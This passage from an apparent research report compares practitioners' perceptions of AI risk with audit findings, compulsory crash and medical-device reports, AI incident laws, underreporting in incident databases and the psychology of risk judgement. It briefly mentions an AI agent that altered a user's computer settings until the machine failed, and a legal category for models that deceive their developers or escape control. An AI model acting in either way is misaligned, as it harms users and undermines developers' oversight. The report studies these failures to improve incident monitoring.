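Executives in McKinsey's survey named inaccuracy more often than any other AI risk. Supply Ontario's buyers evidently knew about the risk too, since they tested for it, but their scoring system gave it almost no weight in the decision. Asking them in a survey whether inaccuracy worried them would probably not have revealed this. The weight buyers give a risk when choosing a product may be a better measure of their concern than their answers to a questionnaire.

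The auditors did not find that any patient had been harmed. Official guidance tells doctors to review the notes, and a doctor who corrects a wrong drug name prevents an incident. But the systems didn't require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed the notes, so a clinic manager could not easily tell whether this safeguard was working.

The auditors also tested whether Ontario's government knew which AI its staff were using. Between April and August 2025, staff visited about 400 AI websites, and a security tool rated 244 of them as unsafe. The one generative AI service the government had approved accounted for 6% of use, and the other popular services made up the rest. Only 3% of staff had completed the optional training on responsible use. Senior officials would have learned very little from an inventory of approved systems about where staff were typing confidential information.

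The government's planned identity-checking system compares a live video of a person's face with their documents. The supplier had tested it on only 214 people, a group that the supplier's own report called "too small". The ministry had not challenged this or planned to monitor the system for bias after launch. It later told the auditors that it had introduced testing with more diverse users, but the auditors have not yet verified this.

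### Do surveys ask about these failures?

Audits repeatedly find missing inventories, untested systems and a lack of monitoring, but most risk surveys did not offer these failures as options. They do not appear among the ten risks that McKinsey's respondents most often called relevant, Allianz's examples of AI risks, or the eight concerns in Gao and colleagues' survey of developers.

Survey and audit findings differ mostly because surveys of perceived risk cover things that could happen, such as a privacy breach, while auditors check whether an organisation has done what it should to prevent them. An executive who ticks "privacy" in a survey may be worried because the company has no list of the AI tools its staff use. The two kinds of evidence can't be ranked against each other without a way to link a missing safeguard to the harms it would have prevented.

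Some surveys cover practices similar to those auditors check. The developers in Gao and colleagues' survey seldom collected users' feedback about failures, which fits the auditors' findings on monitoring. This agreement is worth taking seriously because the two groups are so different. The Chartered IIA already asks about the maturity of risk management and could easily ask whether an organisation has a complete AI inventory.

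All the audited organisations here are public bodies or companies covered by a particular law, whereas most survey respondents work for businesses. Companies rarely publish what their internal auditors find, so the public record wouldn't show whether a private company's controls were better than the Dutch government's or much worse. Auditors also tend to pick organisations that use a lot of AI, which may be better prepared because they have had more practice.

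### Crash reports and known mileage

In June 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered carmakers and operators to report crashes involving driverless cars or advanced driver-assistance systems. A driver using an assistance system remains responsible for the car.

The first results, from June 2022, show why a compulsory count still needs a measure of exposure. Companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance in a little over ten months, and 273 of them (70%) involved Teslas. But Tesla had a very large number of cars with these systems on the road. Its cars also send crash data to the company automatically, whereas another manufacturer might not hear about a crash unless a customer complained. NHTSA warned that it had not adjusted the numbers for how many vehicles each company had on the road or how far they drove,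 so they can't show whose system is safest.

Driverless taxis are easier to assess because the operator owns the cars and knows how far each one has travelled. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports on Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

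Even 270 million miles is too short a distance to compare death rates reliably. Road crashes in the United States kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over that distance, and one crash more or less would greatly change the comparison. Injuries are common enough to give a clear result. Waymo also has an interest in the outcome, and it chose which human drivers to compare itself with. However, outsiders can check its crashes against the reports it must file with NHTSA, which makes its figures more credible than most companies' claims about their own safety.

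Companies that must report incidents don't always report them fully. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a unit of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA learned of the omission partly because the crash was widely discussed, and it might have had more difficulty spotting an omission in a report of a minor crash.

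The regulator also decides which crashes companies must report. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of driverless crashes that caused only slight damage, and of some driver-assistance crashes in which a car needed towing but nobody was hurt. A fall in the number of reports after that date could therefore result from safer cars, the new rules or both. Neither version of the rules requires a report when a driverless taxi runs a red light at an empty junction, one of the near misses described earlier, because there is no crash.

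No comparable rate seems to exist for inaccuracy, the risk executives worry about most. A company that runs a chatbot may know how many questions the chatbot answered but usually doesn't know how many answers were wrong, because most users who get a wrong answer don't notice or don't complain.

### Medical devices and ECRI's hazard list

Medical devices have had compulsory reporting for much longer than AI systems in general. Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. The rules cover devices that contain AI, but they were not designed to show whether the AI was at fault.

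In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices that contain AI. They judged that 108 of the events (25%) were potentially related to the AI. Another 148 reports (34%) didn't contain enough information to tell. If an ultrasound machine with AI software gives a blurred picture, for example, the hospital may not know whether the software, the probe or the person holding it caused the blur, and the manufacturer's report may not identify the cause.

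The number of AI-related events in that sample could therefore be from 108 to 256, or between a quarter and three-fifths of the total. Counting every report about an AI device would overstate AI failures, and counting only the confirmed ones would probably understate them. This uncertainty comes from the content of the reports rather than from a failure to submit them.

Recalls provide a firmer record because a manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6%) a total of 182 times. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, and more than two-fifths of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The share of these devices recalled will probably rise,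 because the newest had been on the market only briefly. A recall doesn't necessarily mean that patients were hurt, since it can be a simple software update.

Errors of measurement and diagnosis are a form of inaccuracy, so the recalls fit executives' main worry fairly well. They match much less closely with a prominent yearly ranking of health technology hazards by ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety. The ranking reflects the judgement of ECRI's experts. It placed AI in health technologies first for 2025 and the misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare first for 2026.

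General-purpose chatbots are not regulated as medical devices, so if a patient follows a chatbot's bad advice about a medicine and ends up in hospital, the FDA's device rules don't require the chatbot's provider to report it. ECRI's top hazard is almost absent from the main compulsory record of harm from medical technology, however often it occurs. The low number of reports is therefore not evidence against ECRI's ranking. But the ranking is a judgement about what deserves attention, and it doesn't prove that chatbots hurt more patients than faulty scanners do.

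The same problem could affect AI scribes. Ontario's auditors noted that England's National Health Service tells its organisations to use only scribes registered as medical devices, which Ontario's procurement did not require. How a country classifies the software may therefore affect whether a device regulator learns of a wrong drug in a patient's notes, even if the error and its consequences are the same.

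### Legal duties to report AI incidents

Few laws specifically require companies to report AI incidents. Wei and Heim found that only China and the European Union had such requirements for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California has since adopted one too. China's rules require providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government, which is different from reporting harm to users.

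The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. The first applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk". Since August 2025, these providers have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, although the Commission could not fine them for breaches until August 2026. Serious incidents under the Act include deaths, serious damage to someone's health, breaches of fundamental rights obligations and major disruptions of critical infrastructure.

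The second duty requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act originally set this duty to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty is of limited use until those requirements apply, because they would help providers detect the failures they have to report.

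California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. The state's first anonymised summary of these reports is not due until 2027, so there are no official yearly figures yet to compare with the risks practitioners perceive.

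These reports could eventually explain failures far better than news stories can. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe an AI agent that had access to a user's computer and changed its settings until the computer no longer worked. A news story can report that outcome, but to find the cause, an investigator would need the log of the agent's actions, the developer's documentation and details of the tools the agent could use. Databases built on public information rarely contain this material, partly because it can reveal private data or trade secrets. A regulator can require a company to hand it over in confidence.

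Companies may not be frank. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries and found that schemes are rarely good for both punishing failures and learning from them, because people who fear a fine have a reason to keep quiet. US aviation deals with this by running separate voluntary schemes alongside its compulsory ones. The Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary schemes, for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. Through them, a mechanic can report a mistake that a colleague caught in time, which would not appear in a crash report.

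The AI laws set their thresholds much higher than that. Air Canada's chatbot cost a customer about C$650, which would not count as a serious incident in the EU or a critical safety incident in California. Most of the invented figures, misquoted policies and faulty summaries behind executives' complaints about inaccuracy would not count either. Even if every company fully complies with these laws, their reports will cover few of the AI failures that most practitioners see at work.

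## Why many failures are never recorded

Reporting laws cover few AI failures, and most of the others reach a public database only if a journalist, a court or a volunteer makes them public. If many are never recorded, a practitioner who worries about a type of failure that rarely appears in the databases may know of cases that the databases are missing.

### Six stages from failure to database entry

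*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* divides the route from a failure to a database entry into six stages, and a failure is recorded only if it passes all six. The workplace failures in this table are hypothetical.

| Stage | What has to happen | A failure that drops out here |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody can notice the harm | An AI tool files some customers' complaints in the wrong folder. The customers give up, and nobody at the company knows they wrote. |
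| Attribution | Somebody recognises that AI helped to cause it | A clerk secretly uses a chatbot to translate a contract, and it gets a payment date wrong. The company pays a late fee and blames the clerk. |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and the record survives | A recruiter notices that screening software marks down people who took parental leave, and phones the supplier. The supplier fixes it, and neither writes anything down. |
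| Disclosure | The record reaches somebody who reports it | An AI agent pays 40 invoices twice. The finance team logs the error and recovers the money, but the log never leaves the company. |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local newspaper in Poland reports that scheduling software gave warehouse staff unlawfully short breaks. No contributor to the database reads it. |
| Scope | The report meets the database's definition | A trade magazine reports that an insurer's AI phone system stopped working for a day. A reader submits the article, but the editors don't normally accept outages. |

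Failures are especially hard to detect with AI agents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that an agent often fails silently, producing plausible but wrong results while appearing to work normally. A company that doesn't know its staff are using AI can't attribute a failure to it. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026*, commissioned by the software company AvePoint, reports that 17.6% of organisations could not tell whether employees were using unapproved AI tools, up from 6.3% a year earlier.

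Whether a failure is recorded depends on a small number of people. The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions by the time of the classification paper, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, although some also set up alerts or run searches.

Failures lost at the early stages are missing from surveys as well as databases, because an executive can't report a failure that nobody noticed or that everyone blamed on an employee. But if a failure is lost at a later stage (disclosure, capture or scope), somebody at the company knew about it, so practitioners can have good reason to worry about failures that are almost absent from the public record.

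### How small differences multiply

Suppose two kinds of failure each happen 1,000 times a year, and each failure must pass six stages to enter the database. If the first kind passes each stage 50% of the time and the second 80%, the database will contain about 16 of the first (1,000 × 0.5^6) and 262 of the second (1,000 × 0.8^6), a ratio of roughly 1 to 17. A risk manager who worried equally about both would be right, but would seem badly wrong to anyone who checked those worries against the database.

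The more common failure can also have fewer entries. If the poorly recorded failure happened three times as often as the other, it would still have less than a fifth as many entries.

One severe loss can have the same effect as six moderate ones. If failures have an 80% chance of passing each of five stages but companies disclose only 5% of cases, the database again ends up with 1.6% of failures. Better detection would then help very little, because even perfect performance at the other five stages would raise the recorded share only to 5%.

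These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But they show how easily unrecorded failures could distort the comparisons with practitioners' concerns. Gao and colleagues found 440 incidents of unreliable performance and 18 of data leaks, or about 24 to 1. If unreliable performance passed each stage 80% of the time and data leaks passed 47% of the time, the two could be equally common. Companies have good reasons to keep leaks quiet, but privacy laws often force them to report them, so the true difference in pass rates could be smaller, or leaks could even pass more often than unreliable performance.

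### A rough check of scale

Surveys give some idea of how much the databases leave out. In McKinsey's trust survey, 8% of about 500 organisations, or roughly 40, reported an AI incident. Stanford HAI published how many incidents those organisations had, in bands. The lowest number in each band gives a minimum total:

| Incidents per organisation | Share of affected organisations | Approximate number of organisations | Minimum incidents |
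|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 29% | 12 | 12 |
| 3–5 | 50% | 20 | 60 |
| 6–9 | 13% | 5 | 31 |
| 10 or more | 8% | 3 | 32 |

The first two bands imply at least about 70 incidents, and all four imply at least 135. These totals are rough calculations from rounded percentages, not figures that McKinsey or Stanford HAI published. Rounding in the 8% alone could put the larger total anywhere from about 125 to 145.

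The AI Incident Database has 362 incidents worldwide for 2025. Many are deepfake scams and other events that no surveyed organisation would report as its own. An earlier study classed 22.7% of the database's entries as workplace incidents. If that share held for 2025, about 82 of the 362 were workplace incidents. Roughly 500 organisations therefore seem to have had more incidents than the database recorded in workplaces worldwide. Many thousands of other organisations also use AI, so the database probably contains only a small fraction of the total.

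The periods appear to match reasonably well. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, the survey's first round asked about incidents from the past year. If the second round did the same, its answers from December 2025 and January 2026 mostly cover 2025.

The definitions match less well. The database also accepts near-harms, which the survey excluded. That should make the database's count larger, so it can't explain the gap. But respondents decided for themselves what to count, and no editor checked their answers. Two organisations could also have each reported the same failure by a supplier they shared.

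Another survey in the 2025 edition shows how much the count depends on the definition of an incident. Accenture and Stanford researchers asked 1,500 organisations with at least $500 million in revenue which types of AI incident they had experienced in the past two years. Adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to make an AI system misbehave, were reported by 56%. That implies at least 840 attacks, or about 420 a year, in this sample alone. The database would exclude many of these, such as attacks that did no damage. The surveys are good evidence that most failures go unrecorded, but their results differ too much to show what share the databases capture.

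### What the databases lose and what they overcount

A failure is most likely to go unrecorded if it is slow, hidden inside an organisation, spread thinly over many people, reported in a language other than English or covered by a confidentiality agreement. The classification paper describes a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. The victims can't afford to sue, and no journalist reports the problem. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

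A failure is most likely to be recorded when it is sudden and dramatic, obviously involves AI, and harms an English-speaking person who complains publicly. Shocking chatbot replies that go viral and fatal driverless-car crashes that a regulator investigates are very likely to be recorded. Cases of algorithmic bias that reach court have a moderate chance.

AI-enabled cyberattacks are hard to count because investigators can establish that data was stolen without learning whether the attacker used AI. The classification paper used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms. The search found one in the year to October 2024 and two in the following year. Verizon's yearly reports counted 927 confirmed data breaches at financial and insurance organisations of all sizes in the first year and 1,300 in the second, but did not say how many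 involved AI. If AI played a part in only 1% of them, there were about nine AI-enabled breaches in the first year and 13 in the second. The researchers concluded that they couldn't tell whether the problem was getting worse. The small number of database entries is therefore very poor evidence that executives worry too much about cybersecurity.

Databases can also count the same event several times. The researchers searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles about the problem, they were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

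Yet the researchers also estimate that chatbots gave an undesirable response in about 4 million such conversations with US users in 2025. Most of these conversations probably did not lead to physical harm, and the estimate applies OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. Still, a database can hold many entries about a few famous cases and very few about the others.

### How risk professionals follow incidents

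Many AI risk professionals depend on the same news coverage as the databases. Between January and April 2026, the classification paper's researchers asked 42 AI risk and safety professionals, 31 by video and 11 in writing, whether and how they monitored incidents. Twenty worked at consulting, finance, healthcare or technology companies, and most of the others worked in research, civil society or government.

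Professionals across these sectors said they relied on news alerts, personal networks and occasional searches. In financial services, compliance teams relied on news links that people shared informally. For some professionals, tracking incidents was secondary because existing frameworks and controls already determined most of their work. Others tested AI systems or studied possible threats, and their priorities depended more on what new models could do and when companies would release them.

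The professionals said that these methods made it hard to tell whether a particular kind of incident was becoming more common. Answers from the 44 people who completed a separate questionnaire are harder to interpret. When asked how hard it was to know which AI risks were increasing, 23 chose the "easy" end of the scale and 13 chose the "hard" end, yet the researchers list this among the tasks respondents found hardest. Some respondents may have misread the scale, since the question asked "how hard" but the highest score meant "very easy". Others may feel better informed than their sources justify.

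If professionals and database editors both learn about incidents from the news, agreement between the professionals' views and the databases is weaker evidence than it seems. If a risk manager ranks deepfake fraud first after reading about it every week, that ranking will match the AI Incident Database well, but the match doesn't show that either order is correct.

### Incentives and confidentiality

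A company that publishes its AI failures may attract lawsuits and lose customers, while much of the benefit goes to other companies that learn from its mistakes. Trout and colleagues observe that developers and deployers have detailed logs of their own failures but rarely share them. Insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their data but doubt that voluntary schemes will persuade developers to reveal embarrassing near misses.

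Confidentiality also makes the existing records harder to use. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a method for finding past incidents that resemble a company's own planned uses of AI. Companies often keep the details of those uses secret for competitive, legal or security reasons, so the method has to rely on what they are willing to disclose.

Employees may keep quiet because they fear being recognised and punished, which Wei and Heim identify as a major reason why people don't report incidents, even when a scheme promises anonymity. Customers often complain, but usually not to anyone who keeps a public record. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider, while only 10% told a government agency. If the same is true of AI, the company running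 a chatbot will know about far more wrong answers than any regulator.

### Lessons from aviation and medicine

One study estimated that the US aviation regulator's reporting systems received 91% of reports of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Most came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. AI incident databases probably receive a far smaller share of reports in their field. A bird strike is a familiar physical event that rarely reflects badly on the crew, but a biased hiring decision can go unnoticed and be expensive to admit.

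Even in aviation, a known accident may have no public explanation. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) cites an industry review of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023, of which only 57% had led to a published final report.

In one study of hospital records that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, about 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. If AI failures at work followed a similar pattern, a law requiring reports only of major harm would leave out more than 99% of them. No comparable study of AI failures exists, so the actual share could be quite different.

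Protection from punishment can encourage people to report incidents that harmed nobody. NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for US aviation since 1975 and has received more than two million reports. It removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use them to punish anyone. However, NASA's similar scheme for US railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim think AI developers might be equally reluctant to take part, because they compete intensely and already share little about their models.

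### More reports without more harm

Incident counts can also rise without AI causing more harm. Kolomiiets cites research showing that news attention per fatal aviation accident increased between 1996 and 2017, while the number of accidents fell. A database that relied on press coverage over those years could have made flying look more dangerous as it became safer.

Growing use of AI also raises the number of recorded incidents. The classification paper found that driverless-car crashes reported to the US road safety regulator rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But it estimates that these cars' mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so reported crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4.

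The fall may be smaller than it appears. The 2025 mileage depends on Waymo's share of all driverless miles, which the researchers estimated by averaging two figures, 49% and 68%. Using either figure alone gives a rate between about 4.4 and 7.5, which is still an improvement. However, the regulator's narrower reporting rules probably also lowered the 2025 count.

Trout and colleagues tried to make a similar comparison for generative AI and other advanced systems. They built an incident index from four sources: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures about harmful content, and Anthropic's disclosures about banned accounts and reported content. Their usage index combined the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text and other data that models processed, and companies' spending on AI models. They scaled each series to equal 1 in 2023,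 where data existed, and averaged them.

By 2025, the incident index rose to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26, so incidents relative to use fell to about 20% of their 2023 level. Leaving out any single series gave a result between 11% and 31%, so the fall doesn't depend on any one series.

The incident index is a poor measure of harm because a banned account may represent harm that Anthropic prevented, and a lawsuit is only an allegation. The one comparison that uses a single company's data for both incidents and use shows much less improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%.

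Underreporting is an even bigger problem for the index. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that growing attention could inflate the AI Incident Database's count, but they suspect that increasing underreporting has a much larger effect. If so, recorded incidents relative to use would fall even if AI became no safer. For underreporting to explain the whole fall, the recorded share of failures would have to drop by about four-fifths in two years, for example from 5% to 1%. That is a large drop, but a database with a few human editors could hardly keep up with a 19-fold increase in use.

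The index is fairly good evidence that more entries alone don't mean AI is failing more often per use, but it is weak evidence that AI has become safer. Even if AI has become safer per use, total harm could have grown because use increased so much.

### Estimating the missing failures from overlap

Researchers in other fields sometimes compare two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both, a method called capture–recapture. Suppose one database has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 appear in both. The first database contains 30% of the second's incidents (60 out of 200). If it contains the same share of all incidents, there must be 1,000 in total (300 × 200 / 60). Together, the two databases contain 440 different incidents, so about 560 are in neither.

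The method requires the lists to be independent, meaning that being in one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. AI incident databases don't meet this condition. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both rely heavily on news, and probably on many of the same articles, so a widely reported failure is likely to appear in both and an unreported one in neither.

This can make the estimate far too low. Suppose 100 of 1,000 incidents receive wide press coverage. Each database records 80% of those 100 and 2% of the rest, so each has 98 entries, and about 64 incidents appear in both. The formula then gives a total of about 150, which implies that the two databases together missed fewer than 20 incidents. They actually missed nearly 870.

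Duplicate entries can push the estimate the other way. If the OECD monitor splits one event into three entries and software matches only one of them with the AI Incident Database, the measured overlap is too small and the estimated total is too large. The two errors may not cancel out.

Kolomiiets faced a more extreme version of the problem when combining aviation records from 128 sources. An earlier design would have used two worldwide accident lists to estimate how many accidents were missing. But the collection already included both lists, so the comparison would have measured part of the collection against itself. Kolomiiets dropped the estimate and explains that more sophisticated statistics wouldn't have fixed the flaw. Comparing RiskNet with the AI Incident Database would have the same flaw, because RiskNet includes that database's reports.

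A better second list would come from a source other than the news, such as insurance claims or confidential reports to a regulator. Severe failures would still be more likely to appear on both lists, so the estimate would probably be too low, but it could serve as a minimum if the matching were accurate. Matching requires enough detail to recognise the same event on both lists. California plans to publish only anonymised summaries of the incidents AI developers report, so a state official with access to the original reports would probably have to do the matching.

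## Why judgements of risk depart from the record

Missing records explain part of the gap between practitioners' worries and recorded incidents. But people also misjudge how common things are when the records are nearly complete, as they are for deaths. Psychologists have studied these errors since the 1970s, and the best-known explanation is that memory and news coverage cause them.

### Judging by what comes to mind

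People often estimate how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named this shortcut the availability heuristic in *Availability*. Someone might estimate the local divorce rate, for instance, by recalling divorces among people they know. The shortcut usually works, because common things tend to be easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

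Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But words that begin with K come to mind more easily than words with K in third place, like "make", and 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

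A second experiment controlled what people had to remember. Listeners heard 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who then judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they remembered, recalling on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the other 20.

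News coverage could affect views of AI in the same way. A risk manager who has read about several faked video calls from chief executives can easily picture one, but may never have read about a chatbot that misquotes a delivery date.

### Judged causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues tested the idea on 41 causes of death. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, which cause in each of 106 pairs killed more Americans, and checked the answers against official statistics. Stroke killed 1.85 times as many as all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose it. People usually picked the right cause when it was at least twice as common as the other.

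In another experiment, people estimated how many deaths each cause led to in a year. The table gives the average estimates of 39 people who had learned that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year. The last column comes from the researchers' count of deaths reported in 184 issues of the local newspaper.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
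| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They also consistently gave higher estimates for tornadoes, floods and homicide than for other causes of similar frequency, and lower estimates for asthma, diabetes and stroke. Lichtenstein and colleagues noted that the first group is sensational and the second consists of "quiet killers". The number of deaths reported in the newspaper predicted these errors better than any other single measure they tried.

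This group's estimate for homicide was less than half the true number, although later writers often say that people overestimate homicide. The estimate was high only compared with the group's estimates for similarly common causes of death, such as suicide.

In 1979, Combs and Slovic followed up with a study of newspapers. According to a quotation in *Charting Death*, they found about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases together, and the homicide articles were more than twice as long. The quotation also gives almost 1,000 times as many deaths from disease as from homicide. The death rates that Lichtenstein and colleagues used give a ratio of about 92, so the larger figure may be a misprint.

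News coverage is still skewed in this way. Our World in Data compared the causes of US deaths in 2023 with coverage by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) reports that homicide and drug overdoses again received far more attention than their share of deaths, and heart disease and cancer received less.

### Biased newspapers, less biased readers

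The other half of the argument, that people's estimates follow the coverage, has held up much less well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, points out that the 1978 researchers never tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes differently. Pachur ran that test on their data and on data from two later studies of the same causes of death, both of which Pachur had helped conduct. One included 45 people in Germany and the other 85 in Switzerland.

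For each study, Pachur ranked the causes of death by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates. Coverage exaggerated dramatic causes in all three countries, but people's estimates did so only in the original American data. If people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes equally, the combined results would be about seven times as likely as if people exaggerated the dramatic ones.

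Deaths among people the participants knew predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did. Pachur infers that people treat the news as an unreliable sample and rely more on cases among their friends and relatives, which still means judging by the examples that come to mind.

The three studies had only 204 participants in total, and comparing ranks can hide errors in the size of people's estimates. Pachur's result also concerns estimates of frequency, so news coverage might still affect how much a risk worries people. The evidence on that is mixed. Pachur cites one study in which Americans and Hungarians perceived risks differently, in ways that largely matched differences in their countries' media coverage, and another in which researchers found no link between changes in coverage over time and changes in perceived risk.

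This limit matters for AI because most of the surveys described earlier asked practitioners whether a risk was relevant or important, not how often it happens. A risk manager could know exactly how rare a catastrophic attack is and still rank it first.

### Five explanations

Availability is one of several reasons why practitioners' worries might differ from recorded incidents. Each leads to a different prediction.

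| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Practitioners go by what they see in the news | They overrate heavily publicised harms |
| They go by their own experience | They overrate failures they have met and discount rare ones they have not |
| They rate what their job makes them responsible for | They neglect harms that somebody else is supposed to prevent |
| They think their own organisation is safer than others | They rate the same risk lower at home than elsewhere |
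| The survey's options steer them | Their ranking changes when the question changes |

#### News or responsibility?

Fraud is a good test of whether developers judge risks by news coverage or by their own responsibilities, because the two should produce opposite results. The press covers deepfake scams widely, so developers who relied on the news would often mention fraud in their model cards. But Rao and colleagues found little about malicious use of any kind in the cards, although fraud is common in the AI Incident Database. Responsibility easily explains this, because stopping criminals who use other people's software is not these developers' job.

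Respondents to McKinsey's trust survey put physical safety near the bottom of the list of AI risks, even though fatal crashes involving driverless cars and driver-assistance systems are among the most publicised AI failures. This is probably because few respondents work with AI that could injure anyone.

Availability could still explain these judgements if what comes to mind depends on the question. A developer describing a translation model would plausibly think of bad translations, even after reading about many scams in that morning's paper. But this makes the theory very hard to test, because it can explain any result if we decide what must have come to mind only after seeing the answers.

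Responsibility has problems too, because the ranking that Gao and colleagues got from developers doesn't closely follow what those developers can control.

AI researchers also worry about what other people do with AI. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024, of whom 77% worked at universities or research organisations. Nearly a quarter of the answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" concerned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses. But two-thirds of respondents would hold the creators of AI accountable for what it does in the real world.

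The comparison is loose because university researchers and developers who publish models are different groups, but it suggests that people in the field know about misuse and leave it out when they describe their own products. If so, the model cards are better evidence of what developers think belongs in a model card than of which risks worry them.

#### Personal experience

People who judge risk by personal experience usually underrate rare events because they have probably never encountered one. Suppose 1% of organisations suffer a serious AI-assisted theft each year, and each risk manager hears about everything that happens at five organisations over ten years. About 60% of managers would hear of no thefts in those 50 organisation-years (0.99^50). The other 40% would hear of at least one, which implies an annual rate of at least 2%, double the true rate. Most managers would therefore worry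 too little and the rest would worry too much, although all face the same risk.

Studies of natural hazards give this explanation some support. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite field surveys in which people judged floods, droughts and similar hazards more accurately when the last serious one was recent or had affected their livelihood.

In McKinsey's surveys, inaccuracy was both the most common worry and the most common problem, which also fits the idea that experience shapes worry. Cybersecurity does not fit, because it was nearly as common a worry but a much rarer problem. Companies also seldom began disclosing a type of risk to investors after an incident involving it, though annual reports are a poor measure of what managers have learned.

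Executives worry about cyberattacks even though most of them haven't had one. They may have read about attacks, or they may be thinking of the cost of one successful attack rather than the number of attacks. They may also have noticed, correctly, that AI is making attackers more capable. Each of these would produce the same survey answer, so the published results can't distinguish between them.

#### Confidence in one's own organisation

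If 80% of companies believed they were less likely than the median company to have an AI failure, at least 30% would be wrong. Detecting this kind of overconfidence requires asking the same people about both their own organisation and others, and none of the survey results described earlier makes that comparison.

The Dutch government organisations that described most of their AI systems as "minimal risk" may have been overconfident, but a higher rating would also have brought them more rules to follow. Overconfident managers would be expected to fear outside attackers more than their own systems' mistakes, but McKinsey's respondents named inaccuracy slightly more often than cybersecurity. Overconfidence could well lower every rating in a survey, but it is less useful for explaining why one risk ranks above another.

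#### Survey options

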